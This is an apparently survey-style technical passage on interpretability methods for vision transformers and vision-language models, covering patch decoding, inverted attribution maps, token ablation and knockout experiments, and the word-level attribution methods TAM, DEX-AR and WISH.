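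The same edit changed at most one of 12 answers at any strength in the three Qwen3 models. These models had answered correctly about the unedited images, so they must have used information about the animal in a form that the direction did not capture.

Huang and Wang found that a concept's name can capture too little of the information a model uses. They showed Qwen3-VL national flags and replaced part of its internal vectors with the corresponding part from a run on another country's flag. Replacing only the component along the direction for the country's name changed nearly every answer to "which country?" but fewer than half of the answers about its capital. Nearly all the capital answers changed too when they used five words per country, chosen to reconstruct how that country's vector differed from those of other countries. A longer list for Canada, made the same way from the vector at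 the last position before the answer, gave the most weight to "Canada", "Canadian", "maple", ".c" and "bc". In the ordinary ranking of words for the same vector, "maple" came 116th and "bc" 7,376th, so a list of the five best matches would have left both out.

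## Must a patch's decoded label match what the patch shows?

Patch decoding applies a classifier's head to a patch's token as if it were the class token. It is the counterpart of the logit lens for vision encoders. In CLIP, it passes the patch's token through the final normalisation and the projection into the space shared with text. The patch's score for "dog" is the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the text vector for "a photo of a dog". Computing a heatmap of these scores takes one forward pass and no gradients.

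A standard classifier predicts from the class token alone, so training doesn't directly reward a patch token for scoring high on "dog" when its patch shows a dog. Even so, Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of last-layer patch tokens, depending on which of seven classifiers they tested. The lowest rate came from a model without a class token, even though it predicts from the average of its patch tokens. A similar model with a class token reached 67%.

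### Carrying a token to the last layer

The head is suited to the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may represent the same content differently. In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore sent a token through the remaining layers with attention between tokens switched off. In each layer, the token receives only its own value, with an attention weight of 1, and then passes through the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the nearest text in CLIP's shared space becomes the token's label.

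The method assumes that a token keeps its meaning if it receives no information from other tokens. But the later layers were trained on tokens that had exchanged information, and a token that hasn't may be unlike any of those. Chen and colleagues found that adding a little random noise at each layer improved their editing results, and they suggest that the noise compensates for this difference.

They tested the labels by hiding the named object in the image. This changed the label's rank by 40% to 120% more than hiding random regions did. They also drew a rollout map for each token and found that it fell on the named object more often than random regions did. Both tests show that the label reflects something in the image, but neither compares the label with the token's own patch. A patch of road labelled "car" would pass both tests if its token had gathered information from a car elsewhere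 in the image.

The labels were useful for editing. When Chen and colleagues wrote "ocean" on 100 satellite images of forests, CLIP recognised only 1% of them as forest. Setting the tokens labelled as text to zero raised this to 98%, while removing the same number of random tokens raised it to 17%. In another experiment, they replaced tokens labelled as cars in images of highways with tokens labelled as aeroplanes from an airport image, and CLIP changed its answer to "airport" in 73% of cases. This result is weaker evidence for the labels, because the aeroplane tokens may also carry information about the surrounding airport.

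### Aligned and inverted maps

Schaffer and colleagues measured how often decoded scores match the location of the object. For each image, they average the correct class's score over the object's patches (S_obj) and over the background patches (S_bg). Their measure, A, is the share of images in which the object's patches score higher:

A = (number of images with S_obj > S_bg) / (number of images)

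They call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. An image counts the same whether the object's patches score slightly or much higher than the other patches. The measure also ignores the scores of other classes. If "dog" scores 4 on the dog and 5 on the lawn, the image counts against alignment even if "dog" is the top class at every patch.

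Schaffer and colleagues used PartImageNet++, a set of photographs with outlined objects. For most models they decoded the second-to-last layer, since training doesn't affect the patch tokens that the last layer outputs. Of 25 classifiers, 17 had an A above 90%, but four were inverted. All the contrastive models were inverted, with an A between 1.5% and 22.5%.

| Model | A | Classification accuracy |
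|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | not compared |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | not compared |

The two ViT-B/16 classifiers in the table have the same architecture and similar accuracy, but nearly opposite maps. One difference is that the second was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights for which the loss stays low under small changes. Among the DeiT classifiers, the Small model's map is inverted, while the Base model's is aligned.

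Several simple explanations for the inversion fail. The inverted classifiers are accurate, so poor accuracy isn't the cause. Token length isn't the cause either, because the classifiers stay inverted when cosine similarity replaces the usual scores. Registers have no consistent effect, since they raised A from 75.6% to 96.8% in the giant DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in the Large one. The softmax in CLIP's training loss isn't necessary for inversion, because Schaffer and colleagues also found it in a SigLIP model they trained with a loss that scores each image-caption pair separately. Scale doesn't help either. In 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, A never exceeded 13.8%, and it tended to fall with more training data and longer training.

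A model can also be aligned for some classes and not others. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were aligned for non-animal objects but unexplainable for animals. One layer earlier, the animal maps were inverted. A single value of A for the whole model does not show this difference.

### The same training data with different seeds

In photographs, background patches may score high because they help predict the class, as lawns do when they often appear with dogs. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out with synthetic images of 20 by 20 pixels, each containing an 8 by 8 pixel object at a random position, surrounded by noise that held no information about the class. They trained small vision transformers on 66 versions of a classification task and 81 versions of a contrastive task, with three random seeds for each.

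The maps depended most on how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background varied more, inverted when the object varied more, and unexplainable when the two varied about equally. Contrastive models tended to be inverted when either varied much more than the other and aligned when the two varied about equally, so even the contrastive objective doesn't always lead to inversion.

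These were only tendencies. In one contrastive setting, three runs that differed only in random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so poor training doesn't explain the differences.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model can classify optimally with any of the three kinds of map. Their example is a transformer with one attention layer, whose input is N numbers, one per patch. One number comes from an object and depends on the object's class, and the others are background noise.

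For a given class, let x be the evidence in one patch, a positive number proportional to how much likelier the patch's content is under that class than under the background. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all patches. Its score for the class is log S plus a constant, where S is the total. The toy transformer computes this score as follows:

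1. Each patch token starts with its own evidence x, and the class token starts with zero.
2. Attention gives every token the same weight. The value matrix includes a free number α, chosen so that each token receives αS.
3. The residual stream adds this to what each token already held. The class token now holds αS, and a patch token holds x + αS.
4. The head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds the constant for the class.

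For the class token, α cancels and the result is log S. When patch decoding applies the same head to a patch token, α doesn't cancel:

patch score = log((x + αS) / α) = log(S + x/α)

Suppose there are three patches, with evidence of 8 for the object and 1 for each background patch, so S is 10. The table leaves out the constant.

| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
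| 1 | 2.303 | 2.890 | 2.398 |
| −1 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 2.197 |
| 100 | 2.303 | 2.311 | 2.304 |

The model's prediction is the same in all three rows, but the map is aligned in the first, inverted in the second and nearly flat in the third. By Theorem 1, the map is on average aligned for every positive α and inverted for every α ≤ −1, and it becomes flat as |α| grows. The alignment and inversion hold only on average because background noise sometimes resembles the class more than the object does. The theorem excludes values of α between −1 and 0 because the head might have to take the logarithm of a negative number. With α = −0.5, for example, the object's patch would give 10 − 16 = −6.

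The construction works as claimed, and it also shows that an inverted map can be informative. With α = −1, a patch's score is log(S − x), which is exactly the score the class token would have if that patch held no evidence. The object has the lowest score because removing its evidence would lower the class token's score the most. Someone who knew α could read the map correctly, but α cannot be inferred from the prediction.

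The logarithm in the head is unusual, since real vision transformers have linear heads. Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head gives the same three kinds of map and still picks the best class, although its probabilities are no longer exact. The toy model is also idealized in other ways. Its embedding calculates the evidence for every class before attention begins, and it needs more dimensions than there are classes, whereas a Base vision transformer has 768 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

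Another difference is that the theorem concerns patch tokens after the last layer, where the loss doesn't affect them, while most results for real models come from the layer before. Schaffer and colleagues therefore decoded the last layer of those models too. Every model stayed in the same category, although A for CLIP-B/16 rose from 2.0% to 14.3%.

The theorem proves that a model can predict well without having an aligned map. It doesn't show which kind of map a real model will have. The synthetic experiments don't show this either, because a photograph has no single ratio of object to background variation. Schaffer and colleagues recommend checking each model.

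Their results also cover only decoding without gradients. In the toy model, the gradient of the class token's score with respect to its attention on a patch is proportional to x/S for every α. Gradient-weighted attention would therefore rank the patches correctly in all three cases, but this doesn't establish that it would do so in real models with inverted maps.

### Repairing CLIP's maps

Earlier researchers treated CLIP's inverted maps as a defect. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) found them in both transformer and convolutional versions of CLIP. They attributed the inversion to pooling, the step that combines the patches into one image vector. To test this, they froze CLIP and trained only new projections into a shared space with text. The maps were still inverted with average pooling, but in the published examples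 they were aligned with max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each dimension. The same patch tokens can therefore produce either kind of map, depending on the projection that decodes them.

They also tried simply reversing the map, so that a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.8.

A year later, much the same team (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributed the problem to self-attention in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They observed that the patch with the highest score often attends to regions with different content. Their fix, CLIP Surgery, compares values with values instead of queries with keys, so each patch attends mainly to patches like itself. It does this in a parallel path through the later layers that skips the feed-forward networks. It also subtracts what the maps for different classes have in common.

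Contrast and overlap measure how well the maps of CLIP-B/16 match object outlines in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Contrast is the average score on the object minus the average on the background, with scores scaled from 0 to 100. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Map | Contrast | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −19.9 | 17.4% |
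| Reversed | 18.5 | 37.4% |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.6 | 55.8% |

Reversing the map more than doubled the overlap, so the original already held a good deal of information about where the objects were. The rest of the improvement required changing the calculation. Most of this remainder may come from the last layer, since replacing the attention there alone raised the contrast on another dataset from −16.7 to 29.1.

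These tests use only classes known to be in the image. Semantic segmentation is harder because the model must choose a class for every pixel. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attention in the last layer of the same CLIP models. On Pascal VOC, comparing values with values raised the average overlap from 13.4% to 45.3% for the Base model and from 6.5% to 24.6% for the Large model. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the Base model improved only from 1.7% to 13.2%.

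Zohra and colleagues also replaced softmax with a function that sets low attention weights to exactly zero. This raised the Base model's overlap on Pascal VOC from 13.4% to 23.3% with standard attention, but lowered it from 45.3% to 42.5% with value-value attention. They found that the change helps most when patches spread much of their attention over regions of other classes.

A repaired map can segment objects better without explaining CLIP better. CLIP Surgery leaves the original path through the network intact, and CLIP still uses that path to compute its image vector. The repaired map shows what a modified calculation can extract from CLIP's weights. Some later methods move even further from the original model. *Looking Beyond the Window* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention in CLIP's last layer with similarities between features from another model, such as DINO.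 The shape of an object in the resulting map may therefore depend more on DINO than on CLIP.

The success of these repairs doesn't prove that the original model was defective either. Switching off attention in the toy model, as in Chen and colleagues' method, leaves each patch with only its own value, so its score becomes log((N + 1 + 1/α)x). With three patches and α = −1, this is log 24 = 3.18 for the object and log 3 = 1.10 for the background. The change aligns the inverted map, although the classifier was already optimal. CLIP's maps may be inverted for a different reason, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether the model is faulty or the way of decoding its patches is unsuitable.

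## Which visual tokens does a model's answer depend on?

To find out which visual tokens a VLM's answer depends on, researchers change tokens or block the connections from them, then check whether the answer changes. A readable label on a token doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

### Three interventions

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph of a dog on a lawn and correctly names the animal.

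Ablation replaces chosen tokens, usually with an average vector. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced parts of CLIP's output in the same way. If replacing the dog's tokens stops the model from answering "dog", the answer depended on something in them. If the model still answers "dog", the remaining tokens were enough.

Attention knockout blocks connections between tokens without changing the tokens themselves. It adds −∞ to the chosen scores before the softmax, which sets those attention weights to zero and rescales the others. For example, if the last token's attention weights are 0.2 on the dog, 0.3 on the lawn and 0.5 on the text, blocking the dog changes them to 0, 0.375 and 0.625. This tests whether the model needs that connection, but the same information can still arrive through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) makes this point about knocking out a question's tokens, since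 intermediate tokens can copy the question's content forward.

Swapping uses a second image, such as a photograph of a cat, with the same question. The researcher copies chosen vectors from the cat run into the dog run at one layer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect as

restoration = (P_swap(cat) − P_dog(cat)) / (P_cat(cat) − P_dog(cat))

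where each subscript names the run. If the probability of "cat" is 0.01 in the dog run, 0.95 in the cat run and 0.48 after the swap, the restoration is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5. A full change to "cat" shows that the swapped vectors can determine the answer, which mere damage to the model would not explain. If nothing changes, the swapped vectors may still matter, because the other tokens continue to supply "dog".

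### Removing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues used ablation to test whether LLaVA-1.5 gets its information about an object from the tokens at the object's location. They chose simple photographs with one small object of interest. To exclude cases where the model guessed the object from its surroundings, they kept only photographs where the model identified the object when it was visible but not when noise covered it.

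They then replaced selected tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images. The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong. Integrated gradients, included for comparison, ranks tokens by adding up gradients as the input changes from a baseline to the real image.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
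|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

When only the object's own tokens were replaced, two thirds of the descriptions still named the object, so the paper's headline drop of over 70% requires replacing the adjacent tokens too. Those adjacent tokens may show the object's edges, or the image encoder may have moved information about the object into them. Replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect, so the location of the replaced tokens matters.

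The published percentages for the first two tasks are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they seem to come from about 40 photographs, although the filtered dataset had 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, with drops of 83% to 96% when the object and adjacent tokens were missing.

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects and picked the best layer for each one. On average, only 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its name, and the best layer was around the 26th of 33. In Qwen2-VL the share was 6.5%. The ablations took place at the input, so the tokens held information that the answer needed well before they were most readable as words. Conversely, in a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, but replacing those tokens did not change the description. The numbers still appeared afterwards, so the language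 model may have produced them itself.

### Reading the image through the question

Neo and colleagues also used knockout to trace how object information reaches the last token, which predicts the answer. They blocked that token's attention to the object's tokens and adjacent ones in windows of about ten layers. On 100 questions, performance stayed at 99% to 100% of normal when they blocked either of the two earliest windows but fell to 82% when they blocked layers 15 to 24. Blocking attention to all the other visual tokens had its largest effect in the first ten layers, where performance fell to 88%. They concluded that the model takes in context early and extracts the object directly from its tokens in the middle to late layers.

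But blocking the object connection in every layer still left 67% of performance, whereas replacing the same tokens had left only 13%, so much of the information must reach the answer another way. Blocking attention from the other visual tokens to the last row of visual tokens had no effect, so this other route did not depend on that row collecting a summary of the image, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

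The tokens of the user's request are one such route. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2, a 76-billion-parameter VLM, to describe 80 photographs. A language model compared the objects in each description with those in InternVL2's normal description, using an F1 score. Because the language model's labels for what counted as an object sometimes differed, even nearly intact descriptions scored only about 0.8.

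When Kaduri and colleagues blocked all attention from the generated words to the visual tokens, the model's descriptions had an F1 score of 0.4. They usually named the main objects but omitted details. One mentioned a cat in a sink but not the toothpaste beside it. The prompt "describe the image" contains nothing about the photograph, so its tokens must have collected the visual information.

When they instead blocked the request's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to 0, even though the generated words could still attend to every visual token. In the published examples, the model apologised that it could not describe images. The model may therefore need the request's tokens partly to detect that there is an image, so the score of 0 doesn't measure how much detail those tokens store.

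Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the request's tokens store about the image. They kept these tokens' internal vectors, discarded the visual tokens and asked new yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was only 46.7% for both counts and colours, where guessing gives 50%, but 73.5% for scenes and 72.5% for artworks. Adding back the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 81.5%, close to the full model's 84.8%. The request's tokens thus hold the image's general content, while many details remain in a small share of the visual tokens.

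### Spatial order in the background

Information about where objects are relative to one another is less concentrated than information about what they are. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs three coloured squares in a row and asked questions such as which colour was to the left of the green square.

Cui and colleagues replaced a square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square on the opposite side of another image. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue from left to right, and the second shows blue, green and red. The red square on the left of the first image receives the tokens of the red square on the right of the second, and the blue square on the right receives those of the blue square on the left. Both squares keep their colours, but their tokens now carry any position information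 the encoder recorded for the opposite side. If the model uses that information, its answer about which colour is on the left should change from "red" to "blue".

In Qwen2-VL, swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but swapping the squares together with the strips of background around them reliably changed it at the input and in layers up to 24. A probe trained to decode order from the objects' tokens also worked on background tokens in strips aligned with the objects.

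The background evidently carries order information that the model uses, but the swap doesn't show how much of the background is necessary. The model's grid was 12 by 12 tokens and each strip was four tokens wide, so two full-height strips would cover two thirds of the image.

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's information about order by taking each square's tokens from an image where it stood alone in the centre, and the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one third expected by chance. Swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers, roughly 11 to 20, now changed the answer. The language model had apparently reconstructed the order and stored it in those tokens. So whether the squares' tokens seem to matter depends on whether the encoder's stronger signal is present.

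The same kind of information matters in ordinary photographs. Strengthening the order directions in all visual tokens corrected 54.5% of a smaller Qwen2-VL model's spatial errors, while strengthening random directions corrected 13.1%. *Where To Look?* (2026) also found that tokens with a strong effect on a VLM's output often do not lie on the relevant object.

### How many tokens can a model lose?

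In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) sorted the visual tokens entering LLaVA-1.5 into three groups. Sinks are nearly identical in every image. "Dead" tokens also vary little across images, lie far from the word vectors and receive little attention. The remaining tokens, about 60%, are "alive". The table gives average scores after removing different groups.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting hallucination |
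|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| Dead tokens (about 30%) | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Same number of other tokens | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 |

Removing dead tokens did no harm and even improved performance at locating objects. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered the score by 5.5 points on that task but only 1.5 on general questions, so many alive tokens are redundant for those questions too. The 40% figure for removable tokens doesn't apply to every VLM. The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL lack these groups of repetitive tokens.

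Fan and colleagues conclude that sink tokens from the image encoder carry little information about the particular image. However, Luo and colleagues had earlier found that LLaVA could answer questions about the overall scene from such tokens alone. Both results can hold if other tokens also supply the information in the sinks, so that the sinks are sufficient for answering some questions but not necessary.

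In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed visual tokens at random. Removing 75% of them reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and a small Qwen3 model on the POPE test of object presence by only about 3%. We can infer little from this result about whether the models use the object's tokens, because some of those tokens usually remain. If an object covers 13 tokens, randomly removing three quarters of all tokens removes all 13 only about 2% of the time (0.75¹³ ≈ 0.024).

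Lan and colleagues therefore also removed objects from the photographs themselves, before the encoder could spread information about them. With unedited photographs, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 97% of POPE questions about objects that were present. This rate fell to 87% when black pixels covered the object's exact shape, and to 71% when a black box covered the whole area. The rate was lower with the box partly because the box also hid the object's silhouette. On another benchmark, MME, the rate fell much further, from 74% to 48% with the exact shape covered and 20% with the box.

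LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time when the object was replaced with an unrelated one, so it often relied on the surrounding scene. It did use the photograph, since its POPE accuracy fell to chance without any image. Neo and colleagues' noise test had excluded such cases, which helps explain why they found a much stronger dependence on the object's location.

A model's preference for an answer can also weaken without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues measured this preference as the margin log p(yes) − log p(no). If the model chooses only between these two words, reducing the margin from 4 to 1 lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.98 to 0.73, and the model still answers "yes". All three ways of altering the object reduced the margins.

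Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correlation*, avoid this problem by scoring tokens according to a change in probability. They set one visual token at a time to zero and measure

effect of token i = |log p(w | all tokens) − log p(w | token i set to zero)|

where w is a fixed answer word. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the score does not distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it. Like other one-at-a-time tests, the score can also miss redundant tokens.

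Zheng and colleagues tested 32 tokens for each of 200 questions in LLaVA-1.5. The tokens' ranking by attention correlated at only 0.25 with their ranking by measured effect. Setting a token to zero and deleting it gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.82.

Because testing every token separately is slow, their pruning method estimates these effects from gradients. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced 1,296 visual tokens to 128. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.6% on questions about text in photographs, but from 86.1% to 67.3% on questions about charts. However, the method removes tokens in stages, starting at layer 8, so the text tokens could already have received information from all 1,296 by then. The model's answers may therefore depend on far more than 128 visual tokens.

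### When the model needs the image

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) removed all visual tokens at once, either partway through the written answer or from a chosen layer onwards. The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which has 36 layers.

| Visual tokens removed | Mathematics (WeMath) | Logic (LogicVista) | General (MMStar) | Illusions (HallusionBench) |
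|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 50.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| After 50 generated tokens | 64.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 73.9% |
| After 100 generated tokens | 69.9% | 42.9% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| In the last 5 layers | 73.1% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| In the last 10 layers | 70.5% | 40.0% | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| In the last 15 layers | 52.1% | 26.1% | 57.2% | 68.9% |

Early removal hurt performance on mathematics and logic the most. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that these tasks need continued access to the image because they involve several steps of reasoning. In all four tests, losing access to the image in the last five layers mattered much less than losing it in the last 15.

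These results show when the model can do without the visual tokens, but it may still rely on visual information held in other tokens. By the fiftieth generated token, the question and the partial answer may already contain what the model needs from the image.

### Why a small effect does not mean a token was unused

Knockout studies had disagreed about whether the last token gets image information directly from the visual tokens or through the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by comparing knockout with swapping. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, they replaced the question's vectors at every layer with those from a run on a second image, so that the question's tokens and the visual tokens supported different answers.

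How much the answer depended on the question's tokens varied with the task, the images and the wording of the prompt. Only 3.3% of answers followed those tokens when the task was to recognise an object in a natural photograph, compared with 91.4% when it was to judge whether one object was to the left or right of another. For the position of a single object, the share was 0% with simple shapes and 89.9% with natural photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the question's tokens more important for recognition.

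For recognition, the swap indicates that the last token gets information about the object directly from the visual tokens. Yet blocking that connection in every layer raised accuracy by 1.4 points. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) defines image dependence as the change in accuracy under knockout, and by that measure recognition would not depend on the direct connection at all.

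When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise but inserted the question tokens' vectors from the original run, the model still recognised 81.9% of the objects. They conclude that the model relies on the question's tokens when it cannot use the image directly.

The same results could arise if the model always uses both routes and the direct one is stronger. Suppose the visual tokens add 6 to the score for "dog" and the question's tokens add 3, while every other animal scores 0. If the direct route is blocked, the answer is still "dog", by 3 to 0. If a swap instead makes the question's tokens support "cat", the answer is still "dog", by 6 to 3, and the probability of "cat" is only about 0.05.

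Blocking each route in turn is more informative when one of the routes is necessary. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) did this for safety judgements, using pairs of images that lead to different verdicts. When the last token could not attend to any visual tokens, at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts remained. When the text after the image could not attend to them, only 24% to 56% remained, so the direct route could not fully replace the one through the text.

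## How is one generated word traced to image regions?

A classifier's score for "dog" depends only on the image. A VLM writes its answer one word at a time (or one fragment, for longer words), and the probability of each word depends on the image, the prompt and the words already written:

p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If a caption begins "a plate with a knife and a", the model may continue with "fork" because the photograph shows one, or because "fork" often follows "knife" in text. Attention knockout can test how much "fork" depends on a region, but running it for every word, head and region takes too long. Faster methods use a few passes through the model to estimate a map of the image regions each word depends on, and they differ mainly in which part of the model they use.

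### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that related words in a caption tend to have similar maps. In one example, an ordinary map for "fork" also highlighted the plate named earlier. Their method, TAM, removes this overlap in five steps:

1. Take the dot product of each visual token's last-layer vector with the output vector for the word, and set negative results to zero. This is the logit lens without the softmax.
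2. Make the same kind of map for every token of the prompt and every word already written.
3. Average these earlier maps, with more weight on tokens that themselves score high for the current word. Earlier copies of the same word get no weight.
4. Multiply the average by a number s and subtract it from the word's map.
5. Smooth the result. In each 3 by 3 window, sort the nine values and average them with the most weight on the middle ones, which removes isolated bright patches. Then set negative values to zero.

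The number s scales E, the average of the earlier maps, to match the word's map A as closely as possible. Least squares gives s = Σ AᵢEᵢ / Σ Eᵢ². Suppose the map for "fork" is 4 on the fork, 3 on the plate and 0 elsewhere, and the average of the earlier maps is 1, 5 and 0 in the same places. Then s = 19/26 = 0.73, and subtracting sE from A leaves 3.27 on the fork and −0.65 on the plate, which is set to zero.

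The subtraction also removes evidence from patches that two words really do share. In "a red car", "red" and "car" may depend on the same patches. If their maps were identical and no other words contributed to E, s would be 1 and the map for "car" would be empty.

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it involves no intervention on the model. Like any map made from last-layer visual tokens, TAM also uses vectors that cannot affect the answer. When the image comes before the text, as in LLaVA-1.5, only the subtraction depends on the sentence, so the map for "fork" before subtraction is the same in every caption of the photograph.

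On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, TAM raised the overlap between a small Qwen2-VL model's maps and object outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. For function words such as "the", the share of the image that stayed dark in the maps rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. The subtraction produced most of the gain on function words, while the filter helped more with objects.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure plausibility. They reject deletion tests for generated text because hiding part of the image changes the words the model writes. Later studies avoid this problem by feeding the model its original words and measuring how probable each one remains with part of the image hidden.

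### Adding up gradients over heads and layers

In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) look for evidence in every layer instead of only the last. At each layer, they apply the logit lens to the position that predicts the word and calculate how the word's score would change if that position attended more to each visual token. These gradients form one map per attention head.

Unlike gradient-weighted attention, DEX-AR does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight. An attention sink with a value vector near zero therefore gets a low score, even if it receives a lot of attention. But a patch that receives almost no attention can get a high score, because the gradient measures the effect of additional attention rather than the contribution of existing attention.

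DEX-AR then weights each head by its highest gradient on a visual token minus its highest gradient on a text token, with negative results set to zero. A head with a visual maximum of 0.5 and a text maximum of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.3, while a head with maxima of 5 and 6 gets zero, even though its visual tokens could affect the word ten times as much as the first head's. To explain a whole sentence, the method weights each word by a similar difference, which suppresses words that seem to follow from the text alone.

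Bousselham and colleagues tested the DEX-AR maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour and measuring perplexity, which rises as the original words become less probable. They plotted perplexity relative to its value for the original image, for removals from 0% to 90%, so the area under the curve would be 0.9 if the removals changed nothing. For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, the area was 2.31 with DEX-AR and 2.17 with raw attention. On questions from the VQAv2 dataset, the areas were 0.93 and 0.88, so removing the pixels that either map ranked highest had little effect on the perplexity of the answers.

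### Estimating the effect of blocking each head

*WISH* (Word-Informed Selection of Heads; Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) chooses heads by a more direct criterion: how far the word's score would fall if the head could not attend to the visual tokens that support the word. It estimates this fall without actually blocking the head's attention.

Consider one head at the position that predicts the word. Let aₖ be its attention weight on token k, and let Gₖ be the gradient of the word's score at that layer with respect to aₖ. Let R be the set of visual tokens to block, and S the sum of their weights. Blocking sets the weights in R to zero and divides all the others by 1 − S, so that they add up to 1 again. If a′ₖ is the new weight, the first-order estimate of the fall is

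fall ≈ Σₖ Gₖ(aₖ − a′ₖ)

Each blocked token loses its whole weight, and every other token gains aₖS/(1 − S). This gives

fall ≈ Σ(k in R) aₖGₖ − [S/(1 − S)] Σ(k not in R) aₖGₖ

Let Ḡ = Σₖ aₖGₖ be the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. The second sum is then Ḡ minus the first, and the expression simplifies to

fall ≈ Σ(k in R) aₖ(Gₖ − Ḡ) / (1 − S)

Blocking a patch shifts its attention weight to other tokens, so the score falls only if the patch supported the word more than the average token did. The centred gradient, Gₖ − Ḡ, accounts for this shift. The denominator accounts for how much the remaining weights grow. If the blocked tokens held 90% of the attention, the remaining weights become ten times as large.

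Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to a sheep patch, 0.2 to a grass patch and 0.5 to text, and the gradients for the word "sheep" are 4, 1 and 2. The attention-weighted average gradient is 1.2 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.4. Blocking the sheep patch would lower the word's score by 0.3 × (4 − 2.4)/0.7 = 0.69. For the grass patch, the same calculation gives 0.2 × (1 − 2.4)/0.8 = −0.35, so blocking it would raise the word's score. WISH blocks only tokens with a positive centred gradient, because otherwise the negative value for the grass would partly cancel the positive value for the sheep. Only the sheep patch has a positive centred gradient here, so the head's score is 0.69.

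The head's output is exactly proportional to its attention weights, so errors in the estimates come only from the feed-forward network and normalisation that follow. These errors appear to be small, since the median rank correlation between the estimates and exact knockouts was above 0.999 for each of six VLMs.

WISH sorts the heads by score and keeps those before the point where the steep initial drop in scores levels off. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote "sheep" in one caption, WISH kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. For the object words in one set of photographs, it kept between 16 and 136 heads, with an average of 59.

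The final map combines the selected heads' positive gradients, as DEX-AR does, after a filter removes isolated bright patches. It doesn't show the quantities used to choose the heads. In the example, the grass patch has a gradient of 1, so it would add to the map even though blocking it would raise the score for "sheep".

### How the three methods compare

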